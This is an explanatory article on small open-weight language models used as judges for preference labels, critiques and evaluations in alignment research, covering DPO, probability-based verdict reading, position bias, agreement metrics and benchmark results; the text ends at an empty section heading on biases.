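# Small open-weight language models as preference judges and feedback generators in alignment research

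## What a small open-weight judge is and how it produces a label

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, often use one language model, called the judge, to assess what another has written. The judge may choose the better of two answers, explain what is wrong with an answer, or decide whether a model went along with a dangerous request. If the judge's verdicts are used to train another model, that model is called the student.

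Many judges are small open-weight models with at most about 14 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run on one graphics card. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4 are typical. Researchers use these models' verdicts in training sets and published measurements, so the models' errors and biases affect both.

### Terms

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters, so that other people can run and retrain it on their own machines. Open weights alone do not make a model fully open. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes a spectrum on which a developer may share the weights with limited documentation or under a gated licence.

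A chat model is a language model further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. That training usually includes safety tuning, which makes the model decline or redirect requests it treats as harmful. Most small judges are ordinary chat models with a grading instruction in the prompt, though a few, such as Prometheus-2-7B, were trained specifically to evaluate.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The preference label is the decision about which answer gets which mark.

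A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any single answer a numerical reward. The usual method, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumes that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards, r₁ and r₂. That probability is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training widens the gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers. Unlike a judge that compares answers side by side, a reward model scores each answer independently, and the higher score wins (*JudgeBench*, 2024).

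Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the student on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ is the probability the student gives an answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference model (normally the student as it was before this training), and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. g(y) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier an answer has become since training began. The loss is lower when this increase is larger for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, and a larger β keeps the student closer to the reference. The formula does not account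 for how sure the judge was. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs the student currently ranks wrongly.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and the student model then learns to earn high rewards. The newer method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), uses a model's comparisons instead. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) expresses this as replacing ℙ_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) with ℙ_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), where ≻ means "is preferred to". This raises the questions of how closely the judging model's preferences match human ones and how its bias affects the student.

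A constitution, in this literature, is a written list of principles that researchers tell a model to apply when it gives feedback.

### Where the practice came from

RLAIF and the constitution both originated at the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles and had a model choose the less harmful of two answers, using one principle drawn at random for each comparison. They mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness. In an earlier stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers.

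The other origin of language-model judges is evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to the 80 two-turn questions in the MT-Bench set. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The practice became commonly known as "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model".

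Anthropic's main results came from closed models of 52 billion parameters, and Zheng and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4, which is also closed. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open model, as a judge, but the results, though promising, were preliminary. Researchers who use an 8-billion-parameter model as a judge are therefore relying on a method that was first tested mainly on closed models.

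Alignment researchers use a small open-weight judge for three jobs. It supplies preference labels for training, writes critiques (feedback on what is wrong with an answer and how to change it), and grades models in evaluations, for instance by deciding whether an answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal. These jobs use much of the same set-up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the set-up that made preference data cheap also made large-scale evaluation possible.

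### Why small and open

Cost is one reason to use a small local model as a judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Its labeller was Google's closed PaLM 2, so the estimate reflects the saving from replacing human labellers with a model of any kind. The further saving from a small local model depends on what it replaces. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a test of 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, calculates the cost of a hosted judge as the number of calls times the price of the input and output tokens. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, against $0.15 and $0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. At those prices, labelling 100,000 pairs in both orders, with prompts of 1,000 tokens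 and verdicts of 10, would cost about $520 with GPT-4o and about $31 with GPT-4o-mini. Cost is therefore a weak argument against the cheapest hosted judges for a single pass, but a stronger one when the judge writes out its reasoning or must score new answers throughout a training run.

Open weights do not change after release, so researchers can reproduce earlier results with the same judge. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) gives this as its first reason for using open judges, because companies update and withdraw hosted models, and nobody can later reproduce or extend a number measured today. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open models, lists the fact that developers cannot recall released weights as a risk, but it also lets another laboratory rerun an old judge. The rerun still needs the right settings, so *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting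 checklist for studies that use judges, asks for the model's version, the date of access and the hyperparameters. It also asks whether a study with a proprietary judge offers an open alternative.

Local judges are also useful to organisations that cannot send customers' data to an outside company. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tests Qwen3 models of several sizes as judges for this reason.

Running a judge on the researcher's own machine avoids the risk of losing access to a proprietary model for submitting harmful text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well judges recognise harmful answers, leaves out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful queries for judgment "frequently triggers account suspensions". The team also worried that interrupted runs would skew the sample. This is one team's experience, and the paper doesn't give a count of suspensions.

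The last reason to use a local model is that it exposes the probability of every possible next token, while hosted services often reveal only some of them. The image-captioning study computed its scores from the probabilities of all ten digits, which ruled out most hosted judges. Its other objection to proprietary models is that nobody can audit their training data. This favours an open-weight model only if the developer has also published the training data.

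None of these reasons requires a model as small as 14 billion parameters. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), an interpretability paper, chose a local judge for cost and reproducibility. Its candidates included Qwen3-14B, but it used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, one of three whose rankings agreed more closely with one another. A smaller model also runs faster and on more modest hardware.

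### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a researcher has one question and two answers to it, X and Y, and wants a preference label.

The judge first receives a prompt. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They ask for a short explanation, warn against being swayed by the order, length or names of the answers, and require the verdict to be given as A, B or, for a tie, C, in double square brackets. The question and the two answers, labelled A and B, follow these instructions. Bai and colleagues used a simpler prompt with the conversation, one principle from the constitution, the two options, and an unfinished sentence ("The answer is:") for the model to complete with a letter.

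Both of these are pairwise prompts, because the judge sees the two answers together. In a pointwise prompt, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. Either kind may include a reference answer for the judge to check against, which helps on mathematics. Pairwise judging takes many calls when there are many candidates. Four answers to one question make six pairs, or twelve calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while pointwise scoring takes four calls. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that no score range worked best across judges and datasets.

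Pointwise scores are still easy to turn into preference pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes having a judge score several answers to each prompt, then marking the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The helpfulness data includes only pairs in which the top score exceeded 6, the scores differed by at least 2 points, and the longer answer was no more than one and a half times the length of the shorter one. The judge had 120 billion parameters, but the filters would work the same way with a small one.

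Next, someone has to read the verdict, and there are two ways to do it. The researcher can let the judge write and then search the text for the letter or the score. Or the researcher can stop at the point where the verdict belongs and look up how probable each verdict token is. For a pairwise prompt this means taking the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescaling them to add up to 1:

$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

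Lee and colleagues compared two responses using the probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2", which gives a soft label such as [0.6, 0.4]. Keeping only the winner turns this into a hard label, [1, 0]. For pointwise scores, where the judge rates one response at a time, they averaged the possible scores from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it: s = Σ i·P(i).

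The probabilities a judge assigns to its possible verdicts hold more information than the verdict it writes. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking the most likely verdict with taking the probability-weighted average of all verdicts, using GPT-4o and three small judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons, and much of the gain came from ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 9 without writing any reasoning, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of the pairs in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. The weighted average picked the better answer in 69% of those ties.

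Written reasoning reduces this advantage, because once the judge has reasoned to a conclusion, it puts nearly all the probability on one verdict. Bai and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60% before training on them. Wang and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time, dropping the reasoning raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%. But when small judges had to name the better of two answers directly, they usually did worse without reasoning, and Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues recommend having judges of this size score answers one at a time, without reasoning, and reading the probabilities.

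A serious objection to reading probabilities is that they can disagree with the judge's written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found that the most likely first token often differed from the answer the chat model went on to write, especially on sensitive topics where the model was likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the written answers more robust to changes in the question. The mismatch can arise because rescaling ignores every token except the verdicts. If "A" has a probability of 0.07, "B" has 0.03 and the remaining 0.90 belongs to words that begin a refusal, then p_A is 0.70, the same as for a judge that gives "A" 0.70 and "B" 0.30. Wang and colleagues reduced the risk by writing the start of the reply themselves ("Rating A:"), so that a score was the natural next token, and they checked the results against human labels.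 It is safer to record how much probability falls on the permitted verdicts before rescaling. This check seems close to essential for a safety-tuned judge that reads harmful text.

Failures are easier to see when the label is read from the judge's text, because the text sometimes contains no verdict. Laddha and colleagues asked their judges whether a solution was correct, allowed 10 tokens for the reply, and used a parser that returned "Undefined" when it found no usable verdict. Llama-3.2-1B gave a readable verdict in 94.02% of 64,824 judgments, leaving nearly 3,900 without one. Every judge tested this way with 3 billion parameters or more gave one at least 99.95% of the time. Models that always reason before answering could not be tested this way because they used up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

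When a judge's reply is unreadable, the researcher's choice of how to record it affects the data. Wang and colleagues recorded a tie in pairwise ranking and the minimum score of 1 in pointwise scoring. In a pipeline that marks the lowest-scoring answer as rejected, that minimum score could cause an answer to be rejected because the judge garbled its reply.

### When the two orders disagree

Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so a pairwise judge is usually run twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Lee and colleagues found this bias strongest in their smaller models. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that swapping cannot change which answer is better, so if the verdict changes, it must be wrong in at least one of the two orders. Their judges were large or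 closed, but the reasoning applies to any judge.

When a judge compares two answers in both orders, the result is a consistent preference if the same answer wins both times and a strict reversal if the same slot wins both times. If the prompt allows ties, the judge may also return a tie in one or both orders. If the prompt forces a choice, only the first two outcomes are possible, so a judge that cannot distinguish the answers still has to pick a slot.

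Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y in both orders. It gives X a probability of 0.70 when X is shown first and 0.40 when X is shown second, which leaves 0.60 for Y. The text verdicts are X and then Y, a strict reversal in favour of the first slot. Averaged over both orders, X gets (0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.55, and the answer shown first gets (0.70 + 0.60)/2 = 0.65. The lean towards the first slot is 0.15 above an even 0.50, three times the 0.05 lean towards X.

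Researchers handle such a pair in several ways.

| Convention | Training label | Result in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Average, kept as a soft label | 0.55 for X, 0.45 for Y | X gets 0.55 of a win |
| Average, rounded to a winner | X chosen, Y rejected | X wins |
| Tie | No winner | Half a win each |
| Discard | The pair leaves the dataset | The pair does not count |

The averaged probability can be kept as a soft label or rounded to a single winner, and the two train a model differently. Suppose the average gives X a 0.55 probability of being better than Y. A reward model trained on the soft label has the lowest loss when it scores X above Y by ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20, and a wider gap raises the loss. With the rounded label, a wider gap always lowers the loss. Standard DPO accepts only the rounded label. At the start of training, the student is identical to the reference model, so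 a pair to which the judge gave a probability of 0.55 has the same weight as one to which it gave 0.99. If the judge's probabilities are calibrated, about 45 of every 100 labels rounded from 0.55 are wrong.

Zheng and colleagues describe a conservative approach in which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other result is a tie. This suits an evaluation, where a tie can sensibly count as half a win for each answer. However, a judge that twice called the answers equal and a judge that twice picked the first slot both produce a tie. The DPO loss needs a chosen and a rejected answer, so in practice a tied pair is either dropped or needs special treatment. *TUR-DPO* (2026) keeps ties and uncertain pairs but gives them smaller weights in training.

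Discarding pairs removes doubtful labels, but it also removes hard cases. In most of the remaining pairs, one answer is plainly better, so the student trains on few close calls. Showing each pair once, in random order, takes the least compute. The judge's bias towards one position then evens out over a large dataset, but whether our pair is labelled X or Y depends on the order drawn.

The evidence on small judges favours averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders of the two responses before picking a winner. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write its reasoning and then choose between A, B and a tie. When they picked a verdict in each order and combined the two, accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7%, counting a tie as half a point. When they averaged the probabilities first and then picked, it was 73.1%. The two methods give the same result when the orders agree, so the whole gain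 comes from pairs where they conflict. For example, a judge that gives X a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.45 in the other reverses its verdict, but the average of 0.70 still favours X. Picking a winner from the average also made the predictions overconfident, raising their mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. Using the average itself as the label kept accuracy at 73.2% and lowered the error to between 0.21 and 0.22.

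The rule for handling ties and conflicting verdicts also changes a judge's published agreement rate. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of 1,343 votes when Zheng and colleagues counted its conflicting verdicts as ties, and on 85% of the remaining 859 votes when they excluded all ties and conflicts. Random guessing would have scored 33% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

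## How often small judges agree with people and with correct answers

Published agreement rates can differ because researchers compare judges against different standards, and a judge can do well by one standard and badly by another. Some researchers compare a judge's verdicts with human preferences. Others use questions with known answers and count the judge as right when it picks the correct solution, even if people would have preferred another. A cheaper option is to treat a larger model's verdicts as the standard.

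### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the standard. It can be high even for a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and a judge marks each answer correct or incorrect. A judge that marks every answer correct is 90% accurate but misses all ten errors.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

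$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters gave verdicts at random, each in its own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

For the judge that marks everything correct, p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. A judge that accepts 85 of the 90 correct answers and 5 of the 10 wrong ones is also 90% accurate, but its p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If half the answers had been correct and the judge had marked half of all the answers correct, 90% accuracy would have given a kappa of 0.80.

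### People and larger models as the standard

*Reliability without Validity* compares 21 judges, of which Qwen3-8B is the only small open-weight one. On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons with expert votes, Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts 81.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.406. The best judge by kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 84.9% and 0.511. Qwen3-8B therefore came close to the strongest models of April 2026, but the benchmark barely separates strong judges from weak ones, since all 21 agreed with the experts between 79% and 85% of the time.

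Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.406, although the paper attributes the gap to it. If chance agreement is about one third, as the paper assumes for three possible verdicts, observed agreement of 81% gives a kappa of 0.72. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, which the kappas appear to include.

People often disagree about which of two similarly good answers is better, and judges make most of their errors on these pairs too. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that such errors do little harm when the goal is a ranking. It uses the same formula as reward models, with a text's underlying strength in place of its reward. Under this formula, flipping a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the gap in strength between the two texts, which is close to zero for a close pair. In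 a simulation, every judge matched the human choice 60% of the time, and the judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Those whose errors fell on pairs far apart in quality recovered the human ranking much less well.

Brocai and Becker also had real judges rank 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. The rank correlation with the teachers was 0.76 for Ministral-3-3B, 0.79 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.68 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.83 for Gemma-3-12B. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-mini also reached 0.83. On 200 student essays, the four small judges scored between 0.67 and 0.74, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67. These results are encouraging for using small judges to rank texts, although chatbots' answers may be harder to rank than school texts. They are less reassuring for DPO, which weights all pairs equally at the start of training, so a wrong label on a close pair counts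 as much as any other label.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested small judges against labels from a larger model, GPT-4o, which it treated as correct. In one test, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters decided whether answers to science questions met each criterion on a list. They were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. Written verdicts scored 0.41 for the smallest model and 0.61 for the largest. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a judge's internal activations, scored 0.79 for the smallest model and 0.86 for the largest, so even the smallest model's probe beat the largest model's written verdicts.

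Scores of this kind measure how well a judge reproduces GPT-4o's judgments, so a small judge loses points whenever it is right and GPT-4o is wrong. A probe trained on GPT-4o's labels can also learn GPT-4o's mistakes.

### Sixteen small judges on ten benchmarks

The fullest evidence on how often small judges agree with known answers comes from Laddha and colleagues. They had two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, answer 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. A program extracted each final answer and checked it against the answer key. Each judge then saw the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response was correct. Most judges did this twice, once with a reply limit of 10 tokens and once with a limit of 8,192, which left room to reason first.

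The other two benchmarks asked for scores from 1 to 5. In SummEval, the judges rated 1,600 summaries that human experts had also rated. In MT-Bench, they rated 80 conversations, and the reference scores came from two much larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The table gives Spearman's ρ for both benchmarks, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

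| Judge | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens | SummEval ρ (people) | MT-Bench ρ (larger models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.76% | 81.77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.92% | 79.91% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.65% | 76.89% | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
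| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.96% | 87.43% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55% | 87.17% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) | – | 88.24% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | – | 88.75% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.22% | 87.61% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
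| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning (3.8B) | – | 83.32% | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Phi-4 had the highest accuracy, at 89.55%, and Qwen3-14B practically matched it. Size mattered less than one might expect: Phi-4-mini came within 1.4 points of Phi-4 with about a quarter of the parameters.

A judge that marked every response correct would have scored 68.4%, the share of responses that were correct when each benchmark is weighted by its size. Llama-3.2-1B scored below this baseline at both lengths, and so did Qwen3-0.6B with 10 tokens. Phi-4 beat the baseline by 21 points overall, but by much less on some benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 85.1% of the responses were correct and Phi-4 scored 88.0%.

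Laddha and colleagues report that about 60 to 65% of the top three judges' errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. If that holds for Phi-4, its kappa was about 0.75 and it accepted roughly one wrong answer in five.

The true accuracy may be higher. Eight judges with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters all scored between 87.3% and 88.0% on ARC-Easy when they reasoned. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the best judges all scored just under 80%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag scores to the need for common sense. But the judges were shown the correct option and only had to compare it with the one the model chose. Such different models could also have reached the same ceiling because the program that extracted the answers misread some responses and gave the judges the wrong target. The team acknowledges that the program may misclassify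 a small fraction of answers, but mentions only mathematical formatting.

Laddha and colleagues conclude that "reliable automated evaluation does not require large proprietary models". Their results support this for the common and useful task of checking a response against a known answer, but not for preference labels on open questions, which have no reference answer. They call judging without a reference a harder task and leave it for later work. They also tested no proprietary judge, so the study contains no direct comparison.

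The MT-Bench results are weaker evidence still, because two large models supplied the standard. Phi-4 ranked first on the summaries, where people set the standard, but ninth on MT-Bench, where Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first. Laddha and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with judgments of overall quality. Alternatively, models trained to reason at length may rate conversations similarly, whether or not people would agree with them. Human ratings of the 80 conversations would help settle this. With so few conversations, the order of the top three judges could easily be noise.

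Accuracy can also be misleading on MT-Bench. When the scores were reduced to whether a conversation deserved at least 4 out of 5, Qwen2.5-1.5B agreed with the large models 70.0% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.016. Phi-4 had 71.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.043, while Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus reached 84.1% and 0.434.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Laddha and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the judge to act as a supportive teacher and give partial credit. With 10-token verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. When they told the judge to act as a highly critical reviewer and had it reason first, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7%, as it began to reject correct answers.

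### Whether reasoning helps

Thirteen of the 16 judges could answer at both lengths, 10 and 8,192 tokens, and reasoning helped them on some tasks and hurt them on others. Eight did better with 10 tokens on mathematics, but the same number did better with 8,192 on general reasoning. With the longer length, for example, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school maths problems, while Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. According to Laddha and colleagues' error analysis, judges that reasoned about mathematics tended to follow the plausible steps of a wrong solution and accept it.

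In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer benefit. They tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with their built-in thinking mode off and on, and showed each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives accuracy without thinking, then with it.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
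| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy across the four categories by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised it by 4.5 points and used 8.2 times the computation. The exception was Safety, where a written list of grading criteria raised Qwen3-4B to 95.3%, well above its accuracy with thinking. On Chat Hard, Qwen3-0.6B stayed below the 50% expected from guessing in every set-up.

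Both studies include all three of these Qwen3 models, so the choice of models cannot explain why the results differ. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B lost 6 points on GSM-Plus in one study, and in the other it gained 19 points on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code.

The most likely explanation is the reference answer. A judge that has one only needs to compare two results, and a long reply gives it more chances to change a correct verdict to a wrong one. Without a reference, the judge has to work out the solution itself, and 10 tokens are not enough for that. Jayarao and colleagues' data support this. When they gave Qwen3-4B a reference answer written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left thinking off, its score on the Reasoning category rose from 77.1% to 85.7%, nearly half the gain that thinking produced. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable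 Domains* (2026) also found that reference answers made open judges with up to 9 billion parameters more accurate on most of five datasets.

This explanation is incomplete, because the judges also had the answer key on WinoGrande and reasoning still helped Qwen3-4B greatly. Formatting may be the cause there. WinoGrande labels its options 1 and 2, and the checking program had to convert these to letters before comparing them. If the judges saw the original labels, a 10-token verdict left them no room to do the same conversion.

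Training probably matters as well. Qwen3 was trained to reason at length in its thinking mode. Llama-3.1-8B had no such training, and Wang and colleagues found that it scored single answers less accurately when it wrote out its reasoning first. For preference labels without a reference answer, the evidence therefore favours letting a model reason first if it was trained for long reasoning.

Thinking adds little on easy pairs. In RewardBench's Chat category, Qwen3-4B was right both with and without thinking on 93.4% of items. On Chat Hard, it was right only with thinking on 22.5% of items and only without it on 4.0%. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses this difference in a judge that writes out its reasoning only when the model's internal signals show that it is uncertain.

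### Hard pairs

JudgeBench tests judges on pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is plausible but wrong. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270. Random guessing would get 50% right. *Reliability without Validity* used 350 pairs, and its results look very different from those on MT-Bench. The table shows accuracy, with kappa in brackets.

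| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% (0.406) | 82.9% (0.616) | 64.5% (0.289) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (0.451) | 88.3% (0.745) | 66.7% (0.309) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.489) | 94.3% (0.879) | 95.6% (0.875) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.511) | 95.6% (0.898) | 96.4% (0.841) |

Qwen3-8B was less than 4 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench but 31 points behind on JudgeBench. It picked the wrong answer in more than a third of the hard pairs. GPT-4o did only slightly better, so it is a poor standard for small judges on questions this hard.

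The comparison may understate how well Qwen3-8B can judge, because the researchers switched off its thinking mode. They also switched off or limited reasoning in the other models where they could, so the frontier models might also score higher with full reasoning.

RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 items ask the judge to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 55.8% for Qwen3-4B and 57.0% for Qwen3-8B when the judges had no extra guidance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger open model, scored 68.3%. Both small judges were close to guessing on items that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, where Qwen3-4B scored 26.7% and Qwen3-8B scored 30.0%.

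Better instructions raised these scores considerably. Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash study 100 labelled cases from each domain and write a reusable guide to judging that domain. With the guides, Qwen3-8B scored 70.5%, higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash without any. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved to 86.8% with guides of its own, which widened the gap between the two models from 11 points to 16. Having Qwen3-8B write a new list of criteria for each question lowered its score to 50.6%. It wrote these lists without seeing the answers, so they often left out important criteria or imposed requirements that did not fit.

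*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports results for open judges too large to count as small models. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 84.0% on JudgeBench and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, or 74.4% without the category of tied answers, which Yue and colleagues left out. The prompts also differed from theirs, so these scores are only roughly comparable with those for Qwen3-8B. The older Qwen3-235B, with almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B, scored 77.5% on JudgeBench and 76.1% on RewardBench 2, so a model's generation can matter as much as its size. Qwen3-8B dates from April 2025, and newer models of the same size may do better on hard pairs than its results suggest.

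For now, the case for replacing large judges with small ones is strong when the prompt contains the answer, but weak when the judge has to find a subtle error unaided. Preference data for a capable student will probably contain many pairs with subtle errors, since both answers will usually look good.

### Other languages and compressed models

Nearly all of these results are for English. Jayarao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on a fifth of M-RewardBench, which has versions of the RewardBench pairs in 23 other languages. It averaged 75.6% without thinking and 84.5% with it, compared with 79.1% and 89.7% on the English set. With thinking, the scores ranged from 80.6% for simplified Chinese to 87.7% for German. The loss is modest, but most of the 23 languages have plenty of text for a model to learn from.

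*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) included Swahili, for which much less text is available. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, compressed (quantised) from the usual 16 bits per weight to 4. This cut the memory it needed to roughly a quarter and let KC run it on an Apple computer. To avoid needing human labels, KC took a good answer in each language and damaged a copy by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, altering numbers, removing names or repeating text. The judge had to choose the original.

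| Language | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

KC combined accuracy, consistency and bias into a single reliability score, which was 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. The difference is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score, though the paper calls it a 23-point gap.

The sample is very small. Each language had 200 verdicts, all based on the same ten original answers, so a few unusual texts could change the result. The drop for Swahili is large enough to be a serious warning, but the differences among the other three languages mean little. The edits may also have done unequal damage. One of them finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic do not have, and shuffling sentences does nothing to a one-sentence answer.

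The test also cannot show how compression affected the judge, because KC did not run the uncompressed model on the same pairs. The weak Swahili results could come from the original Qwen2.5-7B, the compression or both. A researcher planning to use a 4-bit judge can check this by running both versions on a few hundred labelled pairs in the relevant language.

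## Biases towards position, length, style and related models

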